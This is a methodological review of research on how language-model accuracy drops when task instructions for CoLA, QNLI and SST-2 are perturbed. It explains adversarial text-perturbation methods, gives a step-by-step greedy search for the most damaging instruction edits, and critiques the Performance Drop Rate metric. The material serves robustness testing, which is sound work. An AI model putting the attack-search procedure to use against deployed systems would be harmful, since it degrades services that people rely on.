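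The same extra "s" could instead go into the instruction. One instruction used by Agrawal and colleagues begins "Analyze the provided sentence and classify its grammatical correctness." The typing error changes the opening to "Analyze the provided sentences." The request is slightly clumsy but still clear, and "They can sing" is as acceptable as before, as is every other sentence in the corpus. If the model now rejects "They can sing," it has made a mistake, and the typing error is the only change.

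Altering an instruction tests robustness only if the new wording still describes the same task. Zhu and colleagues had human evaluators compare perturbed instructions with the originals. The evaluators accepted a CoLA instruction that contained the misspellings "deciRe" and "grammXatically" because its meaning could still be worked out. They rejected an SST-2 instruction in which "choose between" had become "pause between." The SST-2 labels were still valid, but the instruction no longer made it clear what the model should do with them.

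CoLA has a further complication because the model must look for faults in a sentence, and a misspelled instruction has faults of its own. The model receives the instruction and the sentence as one continuous text, so if it does not separate them properly, it might answer "unacceptable" because of errors in the instruction. This would be a real failure of robustness, but one specific to tasks about the quality of language. Researchers could test for it by checking whether misspelled instructions make a model reject more sentences overall.

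### Known tasks, unseen instructions

A model may fail on a reworded instruction because of the new wording or because it was never good at the task. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these explanations. They took Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA model, and trained it further on 25 datasets from the FLAN Collection, a set of existing datasets rephrased as instructions. They then tested it on GLUE tasks included in its training, but with instructions worded in ways it had not been trained on. They argue that any trouble with these instructions should reflect sensitivity to wording rather than the difficulty of learning a new task.

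Comparing clean and perturbed accuracy controls for some of a task's difficulty, because the task is equally hard in both runs. But a model with little exposure to a task may depend more heavily on the exact wording of the instruction. For example, "acceptable" has a special meaning in CoLA. A model trained on thousands of labeled CoLA sentences could recover that meaning from a damaged instruction, while one that was never trained on the task would have to rely on the instruction.

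Yan and colleagues also expect a model that struggles with new wording for a known task to do even worse on an unknown one. If so, their design gives a conservative estimate of the problem. The expectation is plausible, but it is an assumption of the design, not a result.

The same familiarity makes good results harder to interpret. A model trained on QNLI might recognize the distinctive combination of a question, a sentence and the answer words "entailment" and "not_entailment," and answer correctly while using little of the rest of the instruction. Its accuracy would then be stable under rewording, but this would not show that it could follow a reworded instruction for a new task. The design is therefore better at revealing sensitivity to wording than at proving robustness.

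It also requires knowledge of the training data. Yan and colleagues chose the datasets for their additional training, so they could check that the test instructions were not in them. Outside researchers usually can't check this for a commercial model. They may not know whether it was trained on CoLA or on the PromptBench instructions, which have been public for years.

### Objections to the tasks

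People now ask language models to write programs, draft documents and carry out long tasks with many steps. Labeling a sentence with one of two words is little like most of this work. A GLUE test also gives the model one instruction and one chance to answer, whereas in a conversation the model can ask what the user meant and the user can correct a misunderstanding. Agrawal and colleagues list larger models and tasks beyond classification as subjects for future research.

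Some recent work on sensitivity to wording uses other benchmarks instead of GLUE. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) studies 50 openly available models using ARC and MMLU, two sets of multiple-choice questions. These questions require more knowledge than the GLUE tasks, but their answers are also short and come from a fixed list.

The GLUE format matches one common use of language models. A company might write a single instruction and run it on thousands of customer comments, with another program reading the answers and nobody there to clarify the request. SST-2 results apply most directly to this kind of work.

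A more serious objection is that the score doesn't distinguish between different reasons for a wrong answer. After one perturbation, a model in the study by Zhu and colleagues responded to an SST-2 item with "None of the above choices." They took this as a sign that the model had failed to understand the input. But the reply alone can't show whether the model misread the comment, misunderstood the instruction or classified the comment as fitting neither label.

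Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that scoring methods cause much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, none of them from GLUE, with 12 differently worded prompts for each benchmark. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 on ARC's harder questions by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

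This is strong evidence that a scoring method can create the appearance of sensitivity, but it does not settle whether that happens with CoLA, QNLI and SST-2. Hua and colleagues used fluent paraphrases, not typing errors or wording that a program had chosen to make a model fail. They also found some real sensitivity. When people graded a sample of the answers, 73% of the questions were either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12. For the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the prompt.

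A carefully written scoring program is an alternative to using a language model as a judge. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found that a program that recognized different ways of writing the same result was about as stable as the judge. Two-label tasks should be easier to score than mathematics, but a program that simply searched a reply for "acceptable" would also find it inside "unacceptable," and one that searched for "entailment" would find it inside "not_entailment."

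If a company's software expects one of two words, an answer in the wrong form is a failure, even if the model understood the comment perfectly. But a researcher studying comprehension would treat that as a different problem from a wrong judgment. Reporting the share of replies that fit no label alongside the accuracy would let readers tell the two problems apart.

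## How are instructions perturbed, and how is the loss measured?

Researchers test whether a model copes with rewording by changing the instruction and measuring the resulting loss in performance. The result depends on how they do both. A program that searches for damaging changes will find larger losses than random typing errors would, and the usual measure of loss can give very different failures similar scores.

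### Four levels of change

Zhu and colleagues perturbed instructions with seven methods, which they sorted into four levels. Six of the methods came from earlier work that altered test items rather than instructions. The table shows how each method changed an instruction that begins "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem."

| Level | Method | Type of change | Result in the example |
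|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Small misspellings or a similar word | "instructorr", "answers" |
| Character | DeepWordBug | Small misspellings | "iestructor", "answex" |
| Word | TextFooler | Words with a similar meaning | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" |
| Word | BertAttack | Words that fit the context | "sum" for "answer" |
| Sentence | CheckList | Ten random letters and digits at the end | "KjPJJ2a7RB" |
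| Sentence | StressTest | A pointless statement at the end | "and false is not true" |
| Semantic | Translation | A new version written in another language and translated into English | "Compute the result of" |

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which finds the words that most affect a model's answer and misspells them. It swaps two letters, replaces one, deletes one or adds one, so "Team" becomes "Taem," "Texm," "Tem" or "Tezam." Many classifiers at the time had a fixed vocabulary and treated every word outside it as "unknown," so one wrong letter could make a word unrecognizable to them. Current language models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so a misspelling should do less damage.

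*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses five kinds of edit, which turn "foolish" into "f oolish," "folish," "fooilsh," "fo0lish" and "silly." The last is a different word, and the version of TextBugger in *TextAttack* (2020), the software framework that Zhu and colleagues adapted, also allows word replacements. Zhu and colleagues class TextBugger as a character-level method, but its results don't isolate the effect of spelling.

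TextFooler, described in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), replaces whole words. For each important word, it looks up the 50 nearest neighbors in a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together and opposites far apart. It keeps the neighbors with the same part of speech and checks that the whole sentence stays similar to the original. BertAttack instead uses BERT to predict which words would fit in that position. A word that fits can still have a different meaning, and *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) acknowledges that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. In the mathematics instruction, "sum" fits the sentence but is misleading if the problem is a subtraction.

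The sentence-level methods keep the original words and add distracting text. For CheckList, Zhu and colleagues generated 50 random strings. For StressTest, they used statements such as "and true is true", repeated five times in one version. In a zero-shot prompt, the added text comes just before the sample, so on CoLA a model might mistake a random string for part of the sentence it has to judge.

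For the semantic level, Zhu and colleagues wanted to imitate people from different countries. They had GPT-4 write ten versions of an instruction in each of six languages (Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean), then translated them into English with Google Translate. The resulting wording is varied, but it only weakly imitates how people write in a second language, because text written by GPT-4 and translated by Google Translate is unlikely to contain the typical errors of a Korean or French speaker.

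Agrawal and colleagues used only DeepWordBug and TextFooler. They show what the two methods did to one of their SST-2 instructions:

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Original | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| Character change (DeepWordBug) | Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| Word change (TextFooler) | Estimating the emotion of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |

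A person would have little trouble following either altered version. The misspellings are easy to correct, and "Estimating" is only ungrammatical.

### How a search program chooses the changes

DeepWordBug and TextFooler supply possible edits, and a search program decides which ones to use. Agrawal and colleagues used a greedy search, which takes the most damaging edit available at each step without planning ahead. It works as follows:

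1. The program starts with the original instruction.
2. It makes a list of candidates, each with one further edit to the current version.
3. It discards every candidate that changes a label word, such as "positive," or a stop word, which is a very common word such as "the" or "of."
4. It tests the remaining candidates on the model and measures how much performance each one costs. Every test counts toward a fixed query limit.
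5. It keeps the candidate that does the most damage and returns to step 2.
6. It stops when it reaches the query limit or has no permitted edits left.

Suppose a model reaches 90% accuracy with the original SST-2 instruction. In the first round, "Evaluane" lowers accuracy to 87%, "sentimfnt" to 88% and "clahsify" to 85%, so the program keeps "clahsify." In the second round, it tries more edits on that version. Adding "Evaluane" lowers accuracy to 80%, the largest drop in that round, so the program keeps both errors and continues.

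An attack on a single film comment can stop once the model gives the wrong label. But an instruction applies to every comment in the dataset, so further edits can usually lower accuracy more. Agrawal and colleagues removed the early stopping rule for this or a similar reason, and their program runs until it has no queries or edits left.

The result is close to the worst wording the program could have found, but may not be the worst. A greedy search could miss two edits that look harmless separately but might do great damage together. Agrawal and colleagues' published algorithm also never compares the version chosen in each round with the one it replaces, so the program has to take an edit even if every available one helps the model.

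### A near-worst wording is not a typical one

Zhu and colleagues write that they want to simulate errors that users might naturally make. Some of the edits are realistic. Li and colleagues, for example, included swapped letters partly because people often swap them when typing fast. But "Evaluane" requires pressing N instead of T, which is not an adjacent key on a standard English keyboard. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a database of altered spellings that people really wrote, criticizes the standard machine-made edits because they are based on assumptions about a model's weaknesses rather than on observation.

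A program that selected typing errors by the damage they caused would overstate the loss for ordinary users, even if all the errors were genuine. To estimate that loss, a researcher would collect real errors, sample them in proportion to how often people make them, and average the results. A search for damaging errors tests whether some small change can do serious harm. A company about to run one instruction on a million comments would want to know that, but also how likely it is to write such an instruction by accident.

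Another approach is to test several reasonable prompts without looking for bad ones. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites Sclar and colleagues, who argue that researchers should report how much results vary across plausible prompt formats. Hua and colleagues take this approach, using 12 paraphrases per benchmark. Their results can differ widely from those of a greedy search without either being wrong.

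Selecting instructions by their scores also exaggerates losses, because some score high or low by chance. Zhu and colleagues kept the three best-scoring instructions of each type, then measured the loss on the same dataset they used to search for harmful changes. Suppose that 100 rewordings are all exactly as good as the original, and each changes whether the model is right on 5% of items, with gains and losses equally likely. On 1,000 items, the lowest of the 100 scores would be nearly two points below the original. On 200 items, the number they used for ChatGPT, it would be about four points below. Measuring the loss on a fresh set of items would remove this bias.

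### The Performance Drop Rate

A fall of ten points means more for a model that started at 40% than for one that started at 90%. Zhu and colleagues therefore introduced the Performance Drop Rate, or PDR, which expresses the loss as a fraction of the original score. Agrawal and colleagues use it too. For a classification task, it is:

PDR = 1 − (accuracy with the perturbed instruction ÷ accuracy with the original instruction)

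A PDR of 0 means no change, 1 means the model no longer gets anything right, and a negative value means it improved. If accuracy falls from 90% to 74.7%, the ratio of new to old accuracy is 0.83 and the PDR is 0.17.

The formula counts correct answers that a model could have guessed, so it can understate the damage. On a balanced two-label task, where guessing scores 50%, a model that falls from 90% to 74.7% has lost 17% of its accuracy. Its advantage over guessing has shrunk from 40 points to 24.7, a loss of 38%.

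| Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | PDR | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7% | 0.17 | 38% |
| 60% | 49.8% | 0.17 | 102% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.44 | 100% |
| 90% | 15.3% | 0.83 | 187% |

The first two rows have the same PDR, but one model still does the task fairly well and the other does slightly worse than random guessing. If a model starts at 90% accuracy and falls to guessing on every example, its PDR is only 0.44, so guessing alone can't explain a higher value.

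Zhu and colleagues report an average PDR of 0.83 for Vicuna on SST-2, which would reduce even a perfect score to 17%, far below chance. As with Dolly on QNLI, Vicuna's replies must often have given the wrong label or matched neither label. Much of this problem existed before anyone altered the instructions, since Vicuna's clean accuracy was only 21.1%.

In an appendix on erroneous responses, Zhu and colleagues describe both wrong labels and replies that fit no label, but do not count either kind. The most extreme scores suggest that replies that fit no label can make up most of the errors. GPT-4 scored 63.5% on altered SST-2 items from AdvGLUE with clean instructions. It scored 0% with instructions produced by BertAttack or the translation method, most likely because it stopped giving answers in the expected form.

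On CoLA, the PDR can also be low when a model gives every sentence the same answer. If a model with a clean accuracy of 78% starts calling every sentence acceptable, its accuracy falls to about 70%, and the PDR is only 0.10. If it calls every sentence unacceptable instead, accuracy falls to about 30% and the PDR is 0.62. The Matthews correlation would be zero in both cases, because the model's answers no longer depend on the sentence.

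### When the ratio becomes unstable

PDR is unstable when the original score is low, because it divides by that score. If a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 72% with a new wording, its PDR is −0.2. If it rises by the same 12 points from 2% to 14%, its PDR is −6. PDR cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so one improvement from a low score can outweigh several large losses. Three PDRs of 0.8 and one of −6 average −0.9, which makes it look as if the perturbations helped.

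This happened when Zhu and colleagues took damaging instructions found for one model and tried them on another. BertAttack instructions found for T5 had an average PDR of −1.39 on Vicuna, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, the average means that Vicuna's accuracy more than doubled. A few cases with very low clean accuracy probably account for most of this apparent gain. Reporting the clean and perturbed accuracies next to the PDR would let readers check.

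PDR also doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. Suppose a new wording turns 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same and PDR is 0, although 10% of the answers have changed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures output consistency, the share of items for which a model gives the same answer with different prompts. In this example it would be 90%. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by answering "positive" every time.

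Someone choosing between models may care more about whether the best model stays the best across prompts than about the loss. Hua and colleagues ranked the models separately for each prompt and calculated how well the rankings agreed. For four open models on ARC's harder questions, the average correlation between rankings was 0.92 with a language model as judge but 0.30 with probability-based scoring, low enough that the choice of prompt could easily have decided which model ranked first.

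### How much of a loss could be chance?

A test set is a sample of the items a researcher could have used, so accuracy measured on it has a margin of error. The usual approximation for a 95% margin is 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n], where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of items. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, the margin is about 2.5 points, which gives a range of about 77.5% to 82.5% for the true accuracy. With the roughly 5,500 QNLI items that Agrawal and colleagues used, the margin is about one point.

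Sampling error in both the clean and perturbed scores affects PDR. If the two runs used different sets of 1,000 items, a fall from 90% to 74.7% would give a PDR of 0.17 with a margin of error of about 0.035. With 200 items per run, the margin would be about 0.08. The real margins should be smaller because both runs use the same items, and an item that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. If researchers publish the model's answers to individual items, readers can calculate the exact margin.

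Larger test sets cannot make up for a small number of instructions. Agrawal and colleagues tested six per task, and a seventh might have given quite different results. The ± figure that Zhu and colleagues print next to each average PDR is a standard deviation, not a margin of error for the average. It describes how much results varied between instructions, models and methods.

### Do the altered instructions still mean the same?

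To check whether altered instructions kept their meaning, Zhu and colleagues showed five volunteers a random sample of 100, each next to its original. The sample left out sentence-level methods because those only add text at the end. Zhu and colleagues report that the altered instructions were "at least 85%" acceptable.

The 85% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. According to a chart caption in the paper, it is an average over all volunteers and methods, so some methods may have scored lower. With 100 instructions, the margin of error is about seven points, and it is larger for any single method. The volunteers also saw the original instruction, which the model did not, and this makes a damaged instruction much easier to understand.

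The volunteers were generous in some of their judgments. They accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of an instruction to resolve a mathematical question, but rejected a multiple-choice instruction that addressed the model as "a knowledgeable everybody" and asked for its "rebuttal."

Zhu and colleagues also recalculated the losses without the altered instructions that people rejected. TextFooler's average PDR fell only from 0.31 to 0.29, which suggests that lost meaning explains little of the drop in performance. However, CheckList's average rose from 0.12 to 0.16, even though the volunteers rated no CheckList instructions. The two calculations must therefore differ in some other way, and the paper does not explain how ratings of 100 instructions determined which of the 4,788 to remove. This makes the comparison weak evidence that the altered instructions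 kept their meaning.

TextFooler calls for particular care because its changes may not preserve a text's meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they agreed that TextFooler's changes to reviews preserved the meaning. The average rating was 3.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), close to "not sure." In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike."

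Morris and colleagues note that people's judgments depend on the question they are asked. Jin and colleagues asked whether the altered text was similar to the original, but people may call two sentences similar if they differ by only a few words, even when those words reverse the meaning. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking whether the two texts were equivalent.

TextFooler sets adjustable minimums for how similar a replacement word must be to the original word and how similar the whole text must remain. These limits are supposed to preserve the meaning. When Morris and colleagues raised them to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, people agreed on average that the meaning survived. With these higher minimums and a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. It fell by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets tested.

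Zhu and colleagues set the minimums at 0.6 and 0.84, so their version of TextFooler could make much looser replacements. Morris and colleagues' 2020 result does not transfer directly, because they altered individual texts and tested older classifiers. A clumsy synonym may also do less harm in an instruction than in a film review, where the choice of adjective often determines the label. The result is still a reason to repeat the instruction tests with the stricter limits and see how much of the loss remains.

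The character-level methods have less room to change the meaning. Zhu and colleagues allowed DeepWordBug up to 30 single-character edits, enough to alter more than a third of the 85 characters in the SST-2 instruction above. But they also prevented it from changing the same word twice, so a short instruction can contain only a few errors, and readers can usually work out the intended words.

Agrawal and colleagues used a language model to compare the altered instructions with the originals, and did not report a human check. TextFooler's instructions were less similar to the originals than DeepWordBug's. Less similar instructions tended to cause larger losses, with a correlation between similarity and loss of −0.55 for TextFooler and −0.70 for DeepWordBug. This may be because models perform poorly on unusual wording, or because the larger changes removed information that anyone would need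 to do the task.

Some examples in their paper clearly fit the second explanation. One comes from an instruction for MNLI, the GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another. The original asks, "Does the relationship between the given sentences represent entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" The altered version asks, "Can the ratio between the offered penalty be entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" "Penalty" seems to have been chosen as a synonym for "sentence" in the legal sense. The label words are intact, so a person who knew MNLI might still guess the task, but the instruction no longer mentions two sentences or asks how they are related. If a model answers incorrectly, the altered instruction is at least partly the cause.

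## How much accuracy do models lose when the instruction is perturbed?

In published tests, the average loss ranges from almost nothing to most of a model's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues perturbed instructions for SST-2 in 2023, Flan-UL2 lost 3% of its original accuracy and Vicuna lost 83%. The loss depends on the model, how the researchers chose the new wording, and whether the prompt included solved examples.

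### Six models in 2023

Zhu and colleagues wrote 20 instructions for each dataset, half task-oriented and half role-oriented, and used each one with and without three solved examples. From the resulting 40 prompts, they kept the three best of each of the four types. They applied seven perturbation methods to these 12 prompts, which gave 84 perturbed prompts for each pairing of model and dataset. They left out Vicuna and Llama 2 on four datasets where the output was meaningless, which left 57 pairings and 4,788 perturbed prompts. They then tested GPT-4 on the prompts made for ChatGPT.

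The table gives each model's average PDR, the fraction of its original accuracy that it lost. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Model | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI | All datasets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 0.03 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.20 | 0.05 ± 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.04 ± 0.11 | 0.16 ± 0.19 | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | 0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.21 ± 0.31 | 0.25 ± 0.31 | 0.18 |
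| GPT-4 (prompts made for ChatGPT) | 0.24 ± 0.38 | 0.13 ± 0.23 | 0.05 ± 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 0.24 ± 0.33 | 0.38 ± 0.32 | 0.51 ± 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.83 ± 0.26 | 0.81 ± 0.22 | 0.87 ± 0.19 | 0.69 |

Flan-T5-large started at about 95% accuracy on SST-2 and 85% on QNLI. Its PDRs imply that these fell to about 91% on SST-2 and 57% on QNLI, the latter not far above guessing. ChatGPT fell to about 58% on QNLI. Llama 2 has a higher PDR on QNLI than either, but it started at only 15% and fell to about 7%. These conversions are rough because the clean accuracies cover more instructions than the 12 prompts Zhu and colleagues perturbed.

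GPT-4's average loss of 0.08 is not comparable with Flan-UL2's similar figure, because GPT-4 was tested with instructions made for ChatGPT. Instructions that damage one model usually do much less harm to another. ChatGPT's most damaging BertAttack instructions reduced accuracy by 5% for Flan-T5-large and 8% for Flan-UL2, compared with 21% and 16% for BertAttack instructions made for those models. ChatGPT's BertAttack instructions reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 27%, so instructions made for GPT-4 would probably have reduced it further.

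Replacing words did the most damage on all three tasks:

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI | All 13 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack (words that fit the context) | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| TextFooler (similar words) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Translation | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| TextBugger (mostly misspellings) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
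| CheckList (random string added) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| StressTest (pointless statement added) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Zhu and colleagues report in their results section that models lose 33% of their performance on average under word-level changes, which is the figure for BertAttack. The figure in their introduction is still 39%. The average on PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard*, which publishes the same results online, is also 0.33, and the leaderboard still lists only these six models. Few of the models are near this average. Under BertAttack, Vicuna lost 84% and Llama 2 lost 74%, while the other four lost between 16% and 34%.

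Results also varied widely within a single model. GPT-4's average PDR on SST-2 was 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.38. With the same average, the standard deviation would be only slightly higher, at 0.43, if each perturbed instruction had either done no harm or eliminated every correct answer. So most of the instructions probably had little effect on GPT-4, while a few ruined its performance. Someone who tried only two or three rewordings might easily conclude that the model was robust.

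### The effect of solved examples

Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the losses on all three tasks. For task-oriented instructions, the average PDR fell from 0.31 to 0.22 on SST-2, from 0.43 to 0.24 on CoLA and from 0.46 to 0.30 on QNLI. Giving the model a role made little difference. Across all datasets, the average PDR without examples was 0.33 for task-oriented instructions and 0.34 for role-oriented ones. With examples, it was 0.21 for both.

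Examples probably help because they repeat information that the instruction may have lost, including what to judge and which words to answer with. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that examples also make comparisons between models more stable. When there were typing errors, the rank correlation was 0.82 without examples and 0.95 with them.

### Llama 3 and Flan-T5 in 2025

Agrawal and colleagues tested instructions without examples, perturbing them only with TextFooler and DeepWordBug. With two models, three tasks, six instructions per task and two methods, they had 72 perturbed runs. Before they tried any repairs, the average performance drop rate (PDR) was about 0.125, a loss of about ten percentage points from the average clean accuracy of 80.1%.

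Llama 3 8B had an average performance drop rate (PDR) of 0.192, while Flan-T5 Large, a model about a tenth of its size, had 0.059. Part of Flan-T5's advantage may come from its training data, which included GLUE tasks. TextFooler, which replaces words, caused an average PDR of 0.174, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them, caused 0.077.

The average PDR was 0.102 for CoLA, 0.140 for QNLI and 0.134 for SST-2. The gap between QNLI and SST-2 is too small to mean much, because each figure is an average of 24 runs and a PDR 0.15 higher on a single SST-2 run would have closed it. CoLA's lower figure may partly reflect the use of accuracy, since a model can score well on that measure by accepting every sentence. The paper doesn't report results for each model on each task, so it is unclear whether Llama 3 lost most of its accuracy on one task.

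It is also unclear which data Agrawal and colleagues scored. They describe test sets of about 1,000 CoLA sentences, 5,500 QNLI pairs and 1,800 SST-2 comments. These sizes match GLUE's official test sets, whose labels are secret, but a search program needs labels to score each candidate instruction.

The CoLA and QNLI labels probably came from GLUE's public development sets, which are almost the same size. SST-2's development set has only 872 sentences, the number that Zhu and colleagues used. Agrawal and colleagues may have used the original SST-2 test set, whose labels were public before GLUE existed, or scored the development set and reported the wrong size. Either way, the labels had been online for years before Meta trained Llama 3.

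### Instructions written by people

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, studied wording that people would choose themselves, rather than wording that a search program finds to make a model fail. They collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students in language processing, most of whom would have known how to prompt such models. For each task, 12 students each wrote one instruction that they would use without examples.

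Sun and colleagues compared these new instructions with ones from each model's own training data. They did not use GLUE. Their tests covered MMLU and 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection that includes question answering and classification. The PDRs in this table follow from the average accuracies:

| Model | Instructions seen in training | New instructions | Loss in points | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
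| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 | 0.11 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 | 0.13 |

The average loss in the table is 3.8 points, although the paper's text puts it at more than five. Losses were much larger on some groups of tasks. The accuracy of T0++, an instruction-tuned version of T5, fell from 66.1% to 54.7% on BIG-bench tasks with two possible answers, the format closest to CoLA, QNLI and SST-2. On tasks with more than two categories, Alpaca-7B's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%.

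Results also varied more with new instructions. For Flan-T5-11B on BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation between instructions rose from 1.8 points to 8.5. However, the new instructions were also more specific. Students wrote them for particular BIG-bench tasks, while the seen instructions were general, such as "Pick one category for the following text."

Sun and colleagues also gave Flan-T5-11B a deliberately wrong instruction, taken from its training data for a different task that asked for the same form of answer. On average across seven datasets, the model did better with this instruction than with a correct one it had never seen. This is strong evidence that the model relied on familiar wording and worked out much of the task from the input and the answer options. High accuracy therefore does not prove that a model followed its instruction.

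Sun and colleagues took the permitted answer that the model scored highest, so replies in the wrong form cannot explain these results. Hua and colleagues later found that this kind of scoring can itself cause large swings between prompts. However, Sun and colleagues report that their method usually gave the same accuracy as matching the written answers, which makes it less likely that scoring caused the whole loss.

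Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, tested both damaged instructions and human rewordings. They trained two sizes of T5 on a large collection of tasks with paragraph-length instructions, then tested them on new tasks. They damaged instructions by simple rules and random edits, without searching for the most harmful version. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters, on two groups of tasks that resemble QNLI:

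| Instruction | Entailment, no examples | Entailment, two examples | Answerability, no examples | Answerability, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 | 46.6 | 49.8 | 63.6 |
| Very common words removed | 31.6 | 44.5 | 44.2 | 63.2 |
| Five to ten words replaced | 33.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 60.3 |
| All words shuffled | 8.6 | 41.5 | 20.1 | 59.4 |
| Instruction for another task | 1.2 | 28.3 | 2.4 | 53.3 |

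When words in the entailment instructions were replaced, the model lost about 16% of its accuracy without examples in the prompt and about 6% with them. Even with all the words in the wrong order, a prompt with two examples did slightly better on entailment than the original instruction alone.

The last row seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' result, but Sun and colleagues chose wrong instructions that asked for the same form of answer, while Gu and colleagues drew theirs at random. A score of 1.2% on entailment is far below chance, so the model was probably producing a different kind of output, such as a summary or a corrected sentence.

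For the human rewordings, three graduate students each wrote a new instruction for 23 tasks, and two checkers had to agree that it was valid and sufficiently different. Across the six groups of tasks scored by exact match, the smaller model's average fell from 55.9% to 55.4%, and that of the larger model, with 11 billion parameters, fell from 61.6% to 59.7%. Scores in some groups changed more, and some rose, such as the smaller model's score on entailment, which went from 44.8% to 52.7%.

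All of these prompts included solved examples, so we can't tell from the small losses how much accuracy the models would lose on the same rewordings without examples. The paper's closest evidence is a separate set of prompts without examples. On these prompts, the smaller model averaged 34.1% on a sentiment task, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points between prompts. But they were also much shorter than any in the model's training data, which may have lowered the score.

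### Why the losses differ so much

Differences between models explain only part of the range, because two of the studies got very different results for the same model, Flan-T5-large. Zhu and colleagues measured an average PDR across all datasets of 0.20 with TextFooler and 0.13 with DeepWordBug. Agrawal and colleagues used the same two methods and got an overall average of 0.059, even though they left out the solved examples that usually reduce losses.

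The choice of tasks could account for some of this gap, but Flan-T5-large did badly on QNLI in the earlier study, and QNLI makes up a third of the later one. The searches may also have differed in how many edits they tried. A search that stops early finds milder wording, and Agrawal and colleagues don't report the value of their query limit. Zhu and colleagues also started from the best-scoring instructions, so some of their original scores were probably high by luck.

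The human-written instructions that Sun and colleagues collected produced PDRs of 0.04 to 0.13 without any search for harmful wording. These are better estimates of how much accuracy models lose when an instruction is reworded in an ordinary way, at least for models of that period. However, they come from different tasks, and they measure the drop from an average over familiar instructions rather than from the score of one selected instruction. None of these studies compares human rewordings with searched edits on CoLA, QNLI and SST-2 using the same models and scoring.

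Larger models are not reliably more robust to perturbed instructions. Sun and colleagues tested Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and found that the performance gap between seen and new instructions did not shrink as the models got larger. Zhu and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 on SST-2 and CoLA. The largest was usually the most accurate with clean instructions, but a smaller one sometimes did better with perturbed instructions.

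Newer studies report similar results. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on reworded versions of three benchmarks. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84) but less on SQuAD (−0.47). *LANTERN* (2026), which tested typing errors and altered instructions, also found no consistent benefit from size.

### Why QNLI often suffers most

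In Zhu and colleagues' tests, four of the six models lost a larger share of their accuracy on QNLI than on CoLA or SST-2. One likely reason is that QNLI's answer words reveal less about the task than SST-2's, so a model depends more on the rest of the instruction.

The results with clean instructions support this explanation. The models that were already sensitive to ordinary differences between QNLI instructions lost the most accuracy when those instructions were perturbed. With clean instructions, Flan-T5-large's accuracy varied between QNLI instructions with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with 1.3 on CoLA and 0.5 on SST-2. For ChatGPT, the figures were 7.5 on QNLI, 1.7 on CoLA and 3.3 on SST-2. Flan-UL2, one of the models that lost very little on QNLI, had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points there.

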